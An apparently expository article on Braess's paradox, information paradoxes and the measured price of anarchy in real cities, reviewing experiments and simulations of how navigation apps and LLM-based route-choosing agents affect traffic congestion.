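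The evidence from Stuttgart is weaker still. The writer George Szpiro says that the city improved its road network in the late 1960s, that congestion persisted, and that it eased markedly once the city closed part of the new construction. He gives no traffic counts or travel times, so it's hard to tell whether the cause was the paradox or something else, such as drivers getting used to a new layout. Szpiro also writes that the episode inspired Braess, but Braess recalled wanting to study an algorithm after hearing a talk by the mathematician Knödel. The Stuttgart story is usually traced to a textbook that Knödel published in 1969, after Braess's paper had appeared.

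The paradox may still occur on real roads, but it would be hard to notice because cities rarely close a road while everything else stays the same. Tittel calls it "rarely witnessed in street-networks" in *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, which seems fair.

Laboratory experiments can keep the number of trips fixed. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues paid participants to choose routes repeatedly in networks with and without the extra links, and found that the paradox did not fade with experience. *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) extended this work to a larger network, in which added links increase the number of routes from four to six and make the equilibrium trip more costly for everyone. Such experiments test whether people respond to incentives as the theory assumes, but not how often real roads create those incentives.

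### Drivers who learn of more routes

Navigation apps don't eliminate the paradox. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, simulated individual vehicles and gave drivers either their own past experience or the kind of traffic information that apps provide. The paradox could occur in both cases. Better information helps drivers find the quickest route, which in Braess's network leads them all to the shortcut.

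Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether information can hurt the people who receive it. In their model, each group of drivers knows only some of the roads, and traffic is at equilibrium when no driver knows of a faster route. An informational Braess's paradox occurs when one group learns of more roads, the other groups learn nothing new, and the first group's trips then take longer.

In one of their examples, scaled here to cars and minutes, drivers can take a bypass all the way to the destination or go through town in two stages. The first stage is either North Street or South Street, and the second is either a bridge or a tunnel. At first, 3,250 commuters know only South Street, the bridge and the bypass, while 1,000 locals know only North Street, the tunnel and the bypass. Then the commuters learn about North Street from an app.

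| Road | Travel time (minutes) | Cars before | Minutes before | Cars after | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Street | cars / 200 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| South Street | 7.5 + cars / 100 | 750 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Bridge | cars / 75 | 750 | 10 | 1,500 | 20 |
| Tunnel | 20 | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Bypass | cars / 100 | 2,500 | 25 | 2,750 | 27.5 |

Before the app, every trip takes 25 minutes. North Street is 10 minutes quicker than South Street, so commuters who learn of it start to use it. This slows the locals, who switch to the bypass and slow that down too. Meanwhile, the better connection through town draws more commuters to the bridge, which takes twice as long as before. When traffic settles, every trip takes 27.5 minutes, so learning about a faster street has added 2.5 minutes to each commuter's trip.

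This network is series-parallel, so the ordinary paradox can't occur on it when everyone knows all the roads. Ruling out the informational version takes a stricter condition. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that it can't occur if the network consists of one or more blocks joined end to end, and each route through a block has at least one road that no other route through that block uses. On every other network, it occurs for some travel-time functions and some distribution of knowledge. The example would meet the condition without the bypass, because the two streets would form one block and the bridge and tunnel another. The bypass makes the whole network a single block, in which the route over North Street and the bridge shares both of its roads with other routes.

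Few real networks meet the condition, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the informational paradox is "difficult to rule out in practice". As with Milchtaich's theorem, this gives little indication of how often the paradox happens. They also found that uneven knowledge of the roads doesn't raise the worst-case price of anarchy, which limits the damage.

In experiments with paid participants, information has sometimes raised travel costs. In *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions*, Rapoport and colleagues (2014) told people about the day's conditions on two routes before they set out, and costs rose. In *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox*, Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues (2017) gave people information during the trip, and costs rose in 11 of 12 groups. But in *Route vs. Segment*, Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2015) found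 that real-time information during the trip made no significant difference to the pattern of routes. People without it switched routes more often, but their switches cancelled out.

### Identical advice and overshooting

Information can also do harm by keeping traffic from reaching equilibrium. Suppose two identical roads each take 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes when they carry all the traffic, with travel time rising linearly with the share of drivers on the road. With an even split, every trip takes 60 minutes, which is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum. One morning, 60% of drivers choose the first road, and their trips take 68 minutes, while trips on the second take 52. If an app tells everyone to take the faster road the next day and they all comply, they will all take the second road, and every trip will take 100 minutes. The day after, the same advice will send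 them all back to the first road.

Only one in six of the drivers on the busier road needed to move. The advice was accurate about earlier traffic and would have helped a single driver. It fails because many drivers receive it at once and act on it before the report reflects their response. The price of anarchy on these two roads is 1, so all of the extra travel time comes from poor coordination. This can be avoided if drivers receive different advice or if some of them ignore it.

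In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, published in *Management Science* in July 2026, Noussair and Qiao (2025) tested how drivers respond to such reports. Their experiment had 48 groups of six people in China and the United States. In each round, everyone chose between route a, which cost one point for each driver on it, and route b, which cost two points for each driver. With four drivers on a and two on b, everyone's cost is 4 points. This is the only stable split, and it also has the lowest average cost.

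Each group played 40 rounds with nobody informed, 40 with three of the six informed, and 40 with everyone informed, in varying order. After each round, informed participants saw how many drivers had taken each route. The others saw only their own earnings, which included a random sum that made it hard to work out what their route had cost. Participants received cash for their points in one randomly chosen part of the experiment. Noussair and Qiao report these average costs from the first two parts that each group played:

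| Who was informed | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
| Three of six | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Everyone | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Informing everyone raised costs at first and lowered them later. Both differences from the uninformed rounds were statistically significant, but the difference over all 40 rounds was not. The early increase is consistent with drivers overshooting, since the number on route A varied most early on when everyone was informed. By the last ten rounds it varied least when everyone was informed, because people had learned not to switch to whichever route had been faster in the previous round.

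Real commuters have far more than 40 days to learn, which is a reason to give the later result more weight. But the laboratory roads never changed. Drivers facing a new accident or a closed lane may behave more like the participants in the early rounds, and there are thousands of them rather than six. Finding out whether apps slow whole cities in this way requires evidence from real networks.

### The same warning given to people and AI agents

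People who expect others to follow a tip may do the opposite, which can balance traffic if they don't all do it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari studied this in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (September 2026), using the two identical roads described above. In their main experiment, 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, chose a road in each of 60 rounds. Each agent knew which roads it had taken in the last five rounds and how long each trip took.

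The researchers varied the daily message that all the agents received.

| Message to all agents | Typical average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| The previous day's travel times | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 |

Without a message, too many agents switched roads at once. In one run, the split went from 29:21 to 2:48 because everyone on the slower road switched and most of the others stayed. After that, almost every agent changed roads each morning. With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on one crowded road because they expected a rush to the other, which never came. At a split of 47:3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. Such a split is far from a user equilibrium, but none of the ten groups moved away from it in runs extended to 100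 rounds.

Warning only some of the agents worked much better than warning all of them. In groups of 20, where agents who weren't warned saw the previous day's times, trips averaged 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. Agents who saw the times tended to choose the road that had been less crowded the day before, and warned agents avoided it, so mixed groups split more evenly between the roads.

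The result depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes to trips for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although both already did poorly with the tip alone. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, trips with the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. But a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, so more capable models won't necessarily avoid the problem.

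People did far better than the agents. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants online, put them in twelve groups of 20, and paid them more for shorter trips. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw the previous day's times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, about the same as if they had chosen routes by tossing coins. The participants varied much more in their behavior than the agents did. Some consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced.

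Another 240 people shared the roads with agents, and everyone received the tip and the warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Average trip for people (minutes) | Average trip for agents (minutes) | Average for the group (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

As the rounds went on, people in the groups with 10 or 15 agents increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. This kept the average trip shorter than in groups of agents alone, but the agents had much longer trips than the people. Someone who had delegated the choice to one of 15 similar agents would have spent almost twice as long on the road as someone who chose for themselves.

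The experiment differs from a navigation app, which doesn't use a language model to pick the route. Each agent's prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged it to second-guess the tip. Still, the agents had no shared plan and couldn't communicate. Nearly all of them ended up on one road simply because they responded similarly to the same message.

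## How large is the loss in real cities?

In the most detailed models of real cities, selfish routing increases total rush-hour travel time by about 4 to 8% compared with the best possible routing. Some published estimates are much higher, including an average of 50% for highways around Boston. The higher figures describe the worst level of traffic for a single trip, or come from measurements that probably include other delays.

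If the price of anarchy is P, perfect routing would cut total travel time by a fraction 1 − 1/P. A price of anarchy of 1.05 therefore means a saving of 4.8%, 1.3 means 23% (not 30%), and 1.5 means 33%.

### Two ways to estimate the price of anarchy

No city routes its traffic for the lowest total travel time, so researchers can't observe a system optimum. They either compute one or replace it with a time that no routing could beat.

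Computing it takes a map of the roads, a table of how many people travel between each pair of places, and a travel-time function for every link. From these inputs, a program finds the system optimum by minimising total travel time, Σ f × t(f), where f is the traffic on a link. It finds the user equilibrium by minimising

Σ ∫₀^f t(s) ds

which adds up the area under each link's travel-time curve, from zero to the link's traffic. This sum isn't anybody's travel time. It is useful because moving one driver to another route changes it by the difference between the two routes' travel times, so it reaches its minimum when no driver can save time by switching. The resulting price of anarchy is only as good as the trip table and the functions.

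The alternative is to record how long real trips take and divide that by a lower bound on the best possible time, such as the time to drive the same trip on empty roads. This method requires no trip table or travel-time functions. But the result is an upper bound on the loss, because some congestion would remain even under perfect routing.

### Models of the rush hour

Çolak, Lima and González (2016) modelled the morning peak hour in five urban regions. They estimated trips from at least three weeks of mobile phone records in each region, which show roughly where people are when they use their phones. From these records they inferred where millions of users live and work, then scaled up the commutes using census data on population and car use. They took the road network from OpenStreetMap. The table below gives the average commuting times they found, in minutes. The price of anarchy is the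 second column divided by the third.

| Region | Empty roads | User equilibrium | System optimum | Price of anarchy | Share of congestion delay due to selfish routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 1.08 | 18% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 1.08 | 21% |
| Boston | 19.3 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 1.05 | 16% |
| Lisbon | 22.4 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 1.07 | 27% |
| Porto | 15.3 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 1.06 | 28% |

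The percentages in the last column are shares of the time lost to congestion, as *Big Data for Social Sciences* (2017), a review of research with phone data, correctly reports. They are often misquoted as showing that selfish routing wastes up to 30% of drivers' total travel time. Perfect routing would save between 5 and 8% of all travel time. Porto has the highest percentage in the column, but its drivers lose only 4 minutes to congestion, 1.1 of them because of selfish routing.

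Average savings of 1 to 3 minutes are smaller than the usual variation from weather, events and traffic lights, and Çolak and colleagues concluded that most drivers wouldn't notice them. Some trips would change more. Tens of thousands would become 10 minutes shorter and others would become longer, though more drivers would gain than lose. In one example, the drive from Union Square in San Francisco to the airport would take 25 minutes instead of 20.

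Çolak and colleagues checked their modelled travel times against an online map provider's for the 2,000 busiest origin-destination pairs in each region. The modelled equilibrium times were generally longer than the provider's. They suggest that real route choices lie between the user equilibrium and the system optimum. The model might instead overstate congestion, in which case it may overstate the savings too.

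The loss was smaller still in Twente, a Dutch region of small and medium-sized towns. In *The Potential of Social Routing Advice*, Van Essen (2018) modelled 170,685 trips between 7 and 9 a.m. on a network of 12,974 links. She raised the usual demand by half to represent a very busy morning. Total travel time fell by 3.6% when everyone took the system-optimal routes, which means a price of anarchy of 1.04. Achieving half of this saving would require about 30% of travellers to be willing to take a detour, according to the journal version, *Travelers' Compliance With Social Routing Advice* (2019). Van Essen also cites earlier work on real networks in which the saving was typically 10% at most, or a price of anarchy of 1.11.

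An older, more widely cited set of estimates is much higher. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled the main roads of Boston, London and New York. Their Boston network had 88 junctions and 246 links, with distances and lane counts from Google Maps and a speed limit of 35 miles an hour everywhere. They sent all the traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common and varied its volume. The price of anarchy peaked at about 1.30 with 10,000 vehicles an hour. It peaked at 1.24 for one trip across London and 1.28 for one across Manhattan, from Washington Market Park to the Queens Midtown Tunnel.

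These are the highest values over all the traffic volumes tried, and they assume that nobody in the city makes any other trip. Youn and colleagues report similar results for other pairs of places, but they didn't model a whole city's trips at once. The previous section's result about six Boston streets whose closure would reduce delay comes from the same model, at the same 10,000 vehicles an hour.

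### Estimates from recorded traffic

Models like these assume that drivers are at equilibrium and calculate where they would be. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in another paper called *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, started from recorded traffic instead. They had average speeds for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts, and converted the speeds into traffic volumes with a simple formula.

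Zhang and colleagues then used inverse optimisation, which reverses the usual calculation of equilibrium traffic from a travel-time function. They assumed that the recorded traffic was close to equilibrium and searched for the travel-time function that best explained it. They also adjusted a trip table until it approximately reproduced the recorded volumes. They used the function and the trip table to compute the system optimum for each evening rush hour in April 2012. Total travel time in the recorded traffic averaged about 1.5 times the optimum, with similar averages for highway networks of 24, 74 and 258 links.

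There are reasons to doubt that selfish routing accounts for all of this. The numerator comes from recorded traffic and the denominator from a model, so the ratio is really a product:

(recorded total / modelled equilibrium total) × (modelled equilibrium total / modelled optimum total)

Only the second factor is the price of anarchy. If the trip table misses some vehicles on the road, for example, the first factor rises above 1 and the product rises with it. The daily figures also look noisy. On the 74-link network they ranged from close to 1 to more than 2.2, with no obvious relation to the figures for the 258-link network that contains it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra routes in the larger network, but errors in the estimated volumes and trips could have the same effect. They stress that the results are only estimates because the data and the speed formula are inaccurate.

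In a national science project in Singapore in 2016, students carried a sensor that recorded their position every 13 seconds from nearby Wi-Fi hotspots. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, compared the recorded times of 32,588 morning trips to school by 15,875 students with the best times from Google Directions for the same trips. The recorded total was 1.11 times the Google total for a weekday rush hour and 1.22 times the Google total for light traffic, represented by 7 a.m. on a Sunday. The researchers took these ratios as the lower and upper bounds on the price of anarchy.

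This range, which other researchers often cite, is a poor measure of the loss for drivers, because more than half of the trips in the comparison were by bus or metro. Their ratio was about 1, which lowered the overall figure. For cars alone, the ratios were 1.40 and 1.94.

The rush-hour ratio is also a poor lower bound. Google's rush-hour times are for the fastest route through traffic that selfish drivers have already created. If every driver took the fastest route, the recorded times would match Google's and the ratio would be 1, even if better coordination could save a lot of time. A ratio of 1.40 suggests that many cars took slower routes or stopped on the way, or that the sensors and Google timed the trips differently.

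The comparison with light traffic is more reliable, as an upper limit on the price of anarchy. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues treat the Singapore range as such a limit and infer that the true value is lower. In *Routing Games in the Wild*, a later version of the Singapore study, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras dropped the lower bound and compared recorded times only with the best times on uncongested routes. The ratio was 1.34 overall and 1.86 for cars. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2022), the journal version, calls this ratio the "Free-flow Index" and presents it as the first upper bound on the price of anarchy that uses only measured traffic data.

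Such a bound can be loose, as the five regions that Çolak and colleagues modelled show. Equilibrium travel time divided by empty-road travel time is 1.26 in Porto and 1.68 in Rio, while the price of anarchy is only 1.06 and 1.08. The ratio of 1.86 for cars in Singapore is therefore compatible with a price of anarchy below 1.1, but also with a much higher one.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Traffic | Comparison | Estimate |
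|---|---|---|---|
| Van Essen | Twente, busy morning | Modelled equilibrium and optimum | 1.04 |
| Çolak and colleagues | Five regions, morning peak hour | Modelled equilibrium and optimum | 1.05 to 1.08 |
| Youn and colleagues | One trip in each of three cities, worst volume | Modelled equilibrium and optimum | 1.24 to 1.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Massachusetts highways, evening peak | Recorded traffic and modelled optimum | About 1.5 |
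| Monnot and colleagues, first version | Singapore school trips, cars and public transport | Recorded trips and Google times | 1.11 to 1.22 |
| Monnot and colleagues, later version | Same project, cars and public transport | Recorded trips and uncongested times | At most 1.34 |

Three of these studies cover the Boston area, and their estimates of the price of anarchy are 1.05, up to 1.30, and about 1.5. Boston's roads can't account for such a spread, so most of it must come from differences in the traffic chosen for each study and the method used.

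The price of anarchy depends heavily on traffic volume and is close to 1 when traffic is very light or very heavy. For roads where travel time rises linearly with traffic, Youn and colleagues estimate that the loss is greatest when congestion delay is about as long as the empty-road travel time. In their artificial networks, the price of anarchy averaged over many pairs of places had a single peak at roughly this level of traffic. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021), a survey, describes simulations in which the price of anarchy declines as a power of demand beyond the peak. Choosing the worst traffic volume for one trip will therefore give a higher figure than using a city's actual rush-hour traffic.

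Youn and colleagues also used a much steeper travel-time function, with a tenth power instead of the Bureau of Public Roads' fourth. When traffic is 20% above capacity, their formula adds 124% to the empty-road time, while the Bureau's adds 31%. The two define capacity differently, so the contrast on a given road may be smaller. With steeper functions, a planner could save more travel time. Zhang and colleagues fitted their functions to data and found that travel times were more sensitive to traffic in the morning and evening peaks than at other times.

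All the estimates are for busy periods, and the ratio for a whole day would be lower. Zhang and colleagues found almost no congestion on any of the 258 links on one Sunday evening in April 2012, so better routing could have saved very little time then. If a third of a city's driving time falls in peaks with a ratio of 1.08, and the ratio is 1.01 the rest of the time, the ratio for the whole day is about 1.03.

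Real drivers may not be at equilibrium. In the Singapore data, about 94% of students who always used the same means of transport also kept to the same route, so travel patterns had largely settled, but not on the fastest routes. Monnot and colleagues compared students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left within the same 20 minutes and travelled to the same school by the same broad means, either private or public. Those who weren't the fastest in their group took on average 6 minutes longer than the fastest, with a median gap of 4 minutes 40 seconds. The average trip took about 29 minutes. Walking distances and sensor errors explain some of the gap, but it is far larger than the 1% tolerance that, in theory, can be enough to move total travel time well away from its equilibrium value. Studies that compare recorded trips with an optimum count the time lost on slower routes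 as part of the loss, while models of the user equilibrium leave it out.

The low estimates could also be too low. The models for Twente and the five regions are static, so they leave out any time that better routing could save by preventing spillback. I would still give the low estimates more weight than the higher ones, because they cover a whole region's trips and compare two traffic patterns computed from the same inputs.

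A case study of Zurich in *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) points to another source of disagreement, how to add up different people's losses. The case study models 14,178 trips on a simplified network of 188 junctions and 525 links, under several assumptions about how far one can compare losses between groups of road users. The price of anarchy without tolls depended on the assumption. As tolls increased, it tended to rise and then fall, and the toll at which it peaked also depended on the assumption. The other studies simply add up everyone's minutes, which treats a minute as equally important to everybody.

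### What a small ratio means in hours

Singapore's figures allow a rough conversion into hours. Monnot and colleagues count 2.2 million working people and 400,000 students. If all of them commute on a given morning and 43% go by car, as in the student sample, about 1.1 million people travel by car. At the students' average of 22 minutes per car trip, the possible saving for each value of the price of anarchy would be:

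| Price of anarchy | Saving per person (minutes) | Saving per morning (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.0 | 20,000 |
| 1.08 | 1.6 | 30,000 |
| 1.30 | 5.1 | 95,000 |
| 1.50 | 7.3 | 137,000 |

Nobody has measured which row applies to Singapore. With a ratio of 1.05, as in the Boston model of Çolak and colleagues, commuters would lose about 5 million hours a year over the mornings of 250 working days, or roughly one minute per person per trip.

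## Do navigation apps make a city's traffic better or worse?

Navigation apps probably save their users some time. In simulations, they usually also improve overall traffic while a minority of drivers use them, but the gains often level off as more drivers join, and sometimes turn into losses. Nobody has measured the overall effect in a real city, because there is no comparable city without apps.

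A navigation app can help its users, it can help or harm everyone else on the road, and both effects can change as more people use it. People often cite evidence for one of these claims to support another.

Adolf May supported the development of route guidance in 1989, while working with California's transport department and General Motors, because he expected it to spread traffic out and relieve highways (Cabannes, *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, 2022). By 2018, researchers were warning that the benefits could disappear for both users and non-users as more drivers got routing information (Route Fifty, *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps*, 2018).

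### Why the first app users help more than later ones

Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, model two routes between the same places. The short route is 875 metres, with one lane and a capacity of 900 vehicles an hour. The long route is 1.35 kilometres, with two lanes and a capacity of 1,800. A third of drivers without an app take the short route and the rest take the long one, regardless of traffic. App users take whichever is quicker at the time.

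With 1,500 vehicles an hour, and app users who always follow the advice, the model's travel-time functions give these times in minutes:

| Share of drivers using the app | Short route | Long route | Average app user | Average other driver | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.4 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
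| 30% or more | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The first app users gain a lot because too few people were taking the short route. Their switch reduces traffic on the long route, so the average driver without the app gains too. But trips become two minutes longer for drivers who always took the short route. Once 30% of drivers use the app, both routes take equally long and the app no longer gives its users an advantage.

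The average trip is shortest when 27.5% of drivers use the app. Beyond that, extra app users make the average trip longer, but by no more than a quarter of a second at this level of traffic.

The problem is bigger in heavier traffic. With 2,100 vehicles an hour, the short route is full once about 15% of drivers use the app, but app users keep choosing it because it's still quicker than the long route. Once about 42% of drivers use the app, almost 1,300 vehicles an hour try to enter the short route, which can carry only 900. Nearly 400 an hour join a queue at the entrance, while the long route carries less than half of what it could.

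This result depends on what the app measures. The model's travel times include the time spent on a route but not the wait to enter it, so the queue doesn't deter app users. A real app that detected the queue would send people to the long route sooner. Toso and colleagues also ran 15-minute tests in Aimsun, a program that simulates individual vehicles. When many drivers used the app, the short route still filled up and traffic built up on the access road, but the build-up levelled off instead of growing without limit.

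Some ignorance can help traffic, because well-informed drivers can crowd onto one road. On Pigou's roads, drivers who couldn't tell the two roads apart would split evenly between them, which is the system optimum. *The benefit of ignorance for traffic through a random congestible network* (2025) extends the idea to random networks made of both kinds of road. When there are just enough roads that slow down with traffic to link up across the network, a certain level of ignorance eliminates the loss from selfish routing.

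### Google's simulation of Salt Lake City

The best-known evidence that apps help their users comes from Google. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City on a network of 45,000 road segments. They recreated a day in December 2020, from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., with 82,500 to 137,000 trips an hour. In the baseline, vehicles followed routes actually driven by Google users who had switched on Location History. The researchers then randomly selected vehicles, matching the number whose drivers had requested directions from Google Maps in the same period, and gave each one the fastest route based on traffic shortly before it set out. The other vehicles kept their routes.

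The rerouted vehicles saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO2 emissions on average. About half of them were already on the route the app would have chosen. Those that changed route saved 12.5% of their time and 3.4% of their emissions. The savings are small in minutes because the analysis excluded trips of more than 20 minutes, and 6.5% of 20 minutes is 1.3 minutes.

Parts of the design may understate the benefit. Some baseline drivers may already have been following an app, and the simulated app, unlike real ones, gave no further advice after departure. The pandemic had also reduced congestion. But the simulation was fairly rough, with a typical error in trip times of 25% at 5 p.m. and 17% at 11 a.m. Averaging over many trips can reduce this error, unless the model consistently simulates too much or too little congestion.

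The larger limitation is that the study covers only the first of the three claims. Arora and colleagues compared each rerouted vehicle with the same vehicle in the baseline but reported no results for other traffic. Rerouting may have slowed drivers on the roads that app users moved to and sped up drivers on the roads they left. Arora and colleagues expected larger savings in heavier congestion, which is plausible for a single user but may not hold for a city where most drivers follow the same kind of advice.

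### From no app users to all of them

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning peak traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of app users from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They estimated trips from the GPS records of private cars and obtained real route recommendations from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. To represent drivers with imperfect knowledge, the simulator multiplied the travel time of each road segment by a random number between 1 and 5, then picked the route with the lowest total. The researchers ran each case ten times, changing which drivers used an app.

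Route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one vehicle uses, rose by about 1% at most while few drivers used an app, then fell as more did. Compared with no app use, route diversity when everyone used the same service was 12 to 14% lower in Florence, 4 to 7% lower in Milan and 10 to 14% lower in Rome. Apps concentrate traffic because they suggest similar routes for similar trips. Dividing drivers among several services made little difference, because the services' routes overlapped by 76% on average.

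The effect on CO2 emissions varied more. In light traffic, emissions in Florence and Milan fell steadily as app use rose, and were 2 to 11% lower when everyone used an app. In Rome, three of the six services reduced them and three raised them slightly, including Google Maps, by 2.4%. In heavy traffic, the three cities differed more clearly:

- In Florence, emissions were lowest when 70 to 80% of drivers used an app.
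- In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom kept reducing emissions all the way to full use, when they were 19 to 22% lower. Mapbox and Bing Maps did best at 60 to 70%, with a reduction of about 12%.
- In Rome, the best level ranged from 20% for Bing Maps to 70% for TomTom's fuel-saving routes, and the average reduction at the best level was only 3.3%. At higher levels, four of the services raised emissions above what they were without apps, by between 0.5% and 9.1%.

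Concentrating traffic on fewer roads isn't harmful in itself. Cornacchia and colleagues also simulated an artificial street grid on which every vehicle made the same trip. As more drivers used the app, they converged on fewer roads, yet emissions kept falling. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, emissions levelled off, because the fastest routes for both streams met at the same junctions in the centre.

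Rome may have done worst partly because apps there moved traffic onto major roads that were already busy, whereas in Milan they moved it onto major roads with little traffic. Rome also offers fewer good alternative routes than most cities. *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks* (Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) scored trips in 56 cities from 0 to 10 according to how many routes come within 30% of the fastest and how little those routes overlap. Rome's median trip scored 6.4, compared with 8.7 in Tokyo. In TomTom's data, 12.5% of trips scoring near 0 were among the most congested, compared with 2.2% of those scoring near 10. But low scores are also typical of city centres, which may be congested for other reasons.

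The emission curves don't measure travel time, so a 2% rise in CO2 doesn't mean that trips took 2% longer. The recommended routes also didn't respond to the simulated traffic, because Cornacchia and colleagues had requested them in advance for typical conditions. An app would therefore keep sending vehicles onto a road that had already jammed in the simulation. The researchers suspect that feedback between real apps and real traffic makes concentration worse, and that their figures are therefore too low. But live data would also steer some vehicles away from a new jam, so the simulated losses at very high levels of app use could just as well be too high.

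In *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024), Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues simulated about 130,000 vehicles in part of Fremont, California, between 2 and 8 p.m. App users could change route during the trip as travel times changed from minute to minute, while other drivers kept to their original route. Traffic flowed best when 30 to 60% of drivers used the app. It flowed poorly at 0%, when nobody could avoid a jam, and again at 90 and 100%.

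Bagabaldo and colleagues also modelled congestion as an epidemic, in which a congested road counts as infected and a cleared road as recovered. The basic reproduction number is the rate at which congestion spreads divided by the rate at which it clears, and it was lowest when 40% of drivers used the app. The differences were moderate, with values of 1.34 at 50% and 1.45 at 100%. A road counted as congested whenever traffic moved at less than 90% of the speed limit, which includes mild slowdowns. The epidemic model summarises the same simulated traffic as the other measures, so it adds little independent support for the 30 to 60% range.

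That range isn't a sensible target for other cities, because the best level of use in heavy traffic was 20% for Bing Maps in Rome and 100% for Google Maps in Milan. A city would also need to know how many of its drivers follow an app's advice. Arora and colleagues set the number of rerouted vehicles by counting requests for directions, but drivers may not follow the directions they request.

### How close apps bring traffic to equilibrium

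Apps move traffic towards the user equilibrium, and the average marginal regret measures how far away it still is. This is the average time that drivers could save by switching to the fastest route if everyone else stayed where they were. Cabannes, who calls it the average deviation incentive, calculates it as

Σ t(f) × (f − y) / number of trips

Here f is the traffic on a road, t(f) is the travel time, and y is the traffic the road would carry if everyone took the fastest route at current travel times. The sum covers all roads, and an analyst can calculate it from traffic counts, travel times and a trip table, without knowing anyone's route.

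When drivers split evenly between Pigou's two roads, the 500 on the wide road could each save 30 minutes by switching and the other 500 could save nothing, so the average marginal regret is 15 minutes. At the user equilibrium, the average marginal regret is zero, even though the average trip takes longer.

Cabannes proved that regret never rises as the share of app users grows, and that it reaches zero when everyone uses an app. The proof assumes that app users know every route, that other drivers know only some, that all drivers take the fastest route they know, and that travel times rise with traffic. The price of anarchy, however, can rise or fall as that share grows, depending on the network.

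In a model of Los Angeles with 96,077 origin-destination pairs, regret fell steadily as app use rose. Cabannes followed one of these trips, from near Compton to just north of Burbank. Until 35% of drivers had an app, almost all app users on this trip took a shortcut via the I-210 freeway through Pasadena. By then, drivers on other trips had filled the shortcut, and at higher levels of app use everyone on this trip stopped using it.

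In a more detailed simulation of the I-210 and nearby roads, Cabannes varied the share of app users for a single origin and destination from 10 to 90%, with over 75,000 vehicles entering the network each hour. Regret fell overall as the share grew, but rose slightly at 30, 50, 80 and 90%. The simulated app overshot because it didn't forecast how its own users would change travel times. Out-of-date information makes this worse. *Impact on Traffic of Route Recommendations* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2024) found that delayed recommendations can prevent traffic from stabilizing.

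### What would drivers do without an app?

Whether apps appear to help depends heavily on what a study assumes about drivers who don't have one. Cabannes demonstrates this on a Braess network with 100 vehicles. Under his travel-time functions, a trip takes 3.75 units of time when everyone uses an app, regardless of what drivers without one are assumed to know. If drivers without an app know only the route over the shortcut, they all crowd onto it when nobody has an app, and a trip takes 4.25 units. Full app use then makes everyone faster. If they instead know both of the old routes but not the shortcut, they split evenly when nobody has an app, and a trip takes 3.5 units. Full app use then makes everyone slower.

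The same issue affects the city simulations. Cornacchia and colleagues found that apps move traffic onto highways and main arterial roads. These roads make up about 6% of the network, and in Florence their share of emissions rose from 18% with no app users to 36% when everyone used TomTom's fastest routes. In Cabannes's simplest model, apps instead move drivers off the highway and onto smaller roads. Much of the difference comes from how the models treat drivers without apps. In Cornacchia's model, random errors scatter these drivers over minor roads, so using an app brings them back to the main ones. In Cabannes's model, they stay on the highway however slow it gets, until an app gives them another route. Real drivers probably do some of both, so we can't tell from either model alone whether apps add to cut-through traffic.

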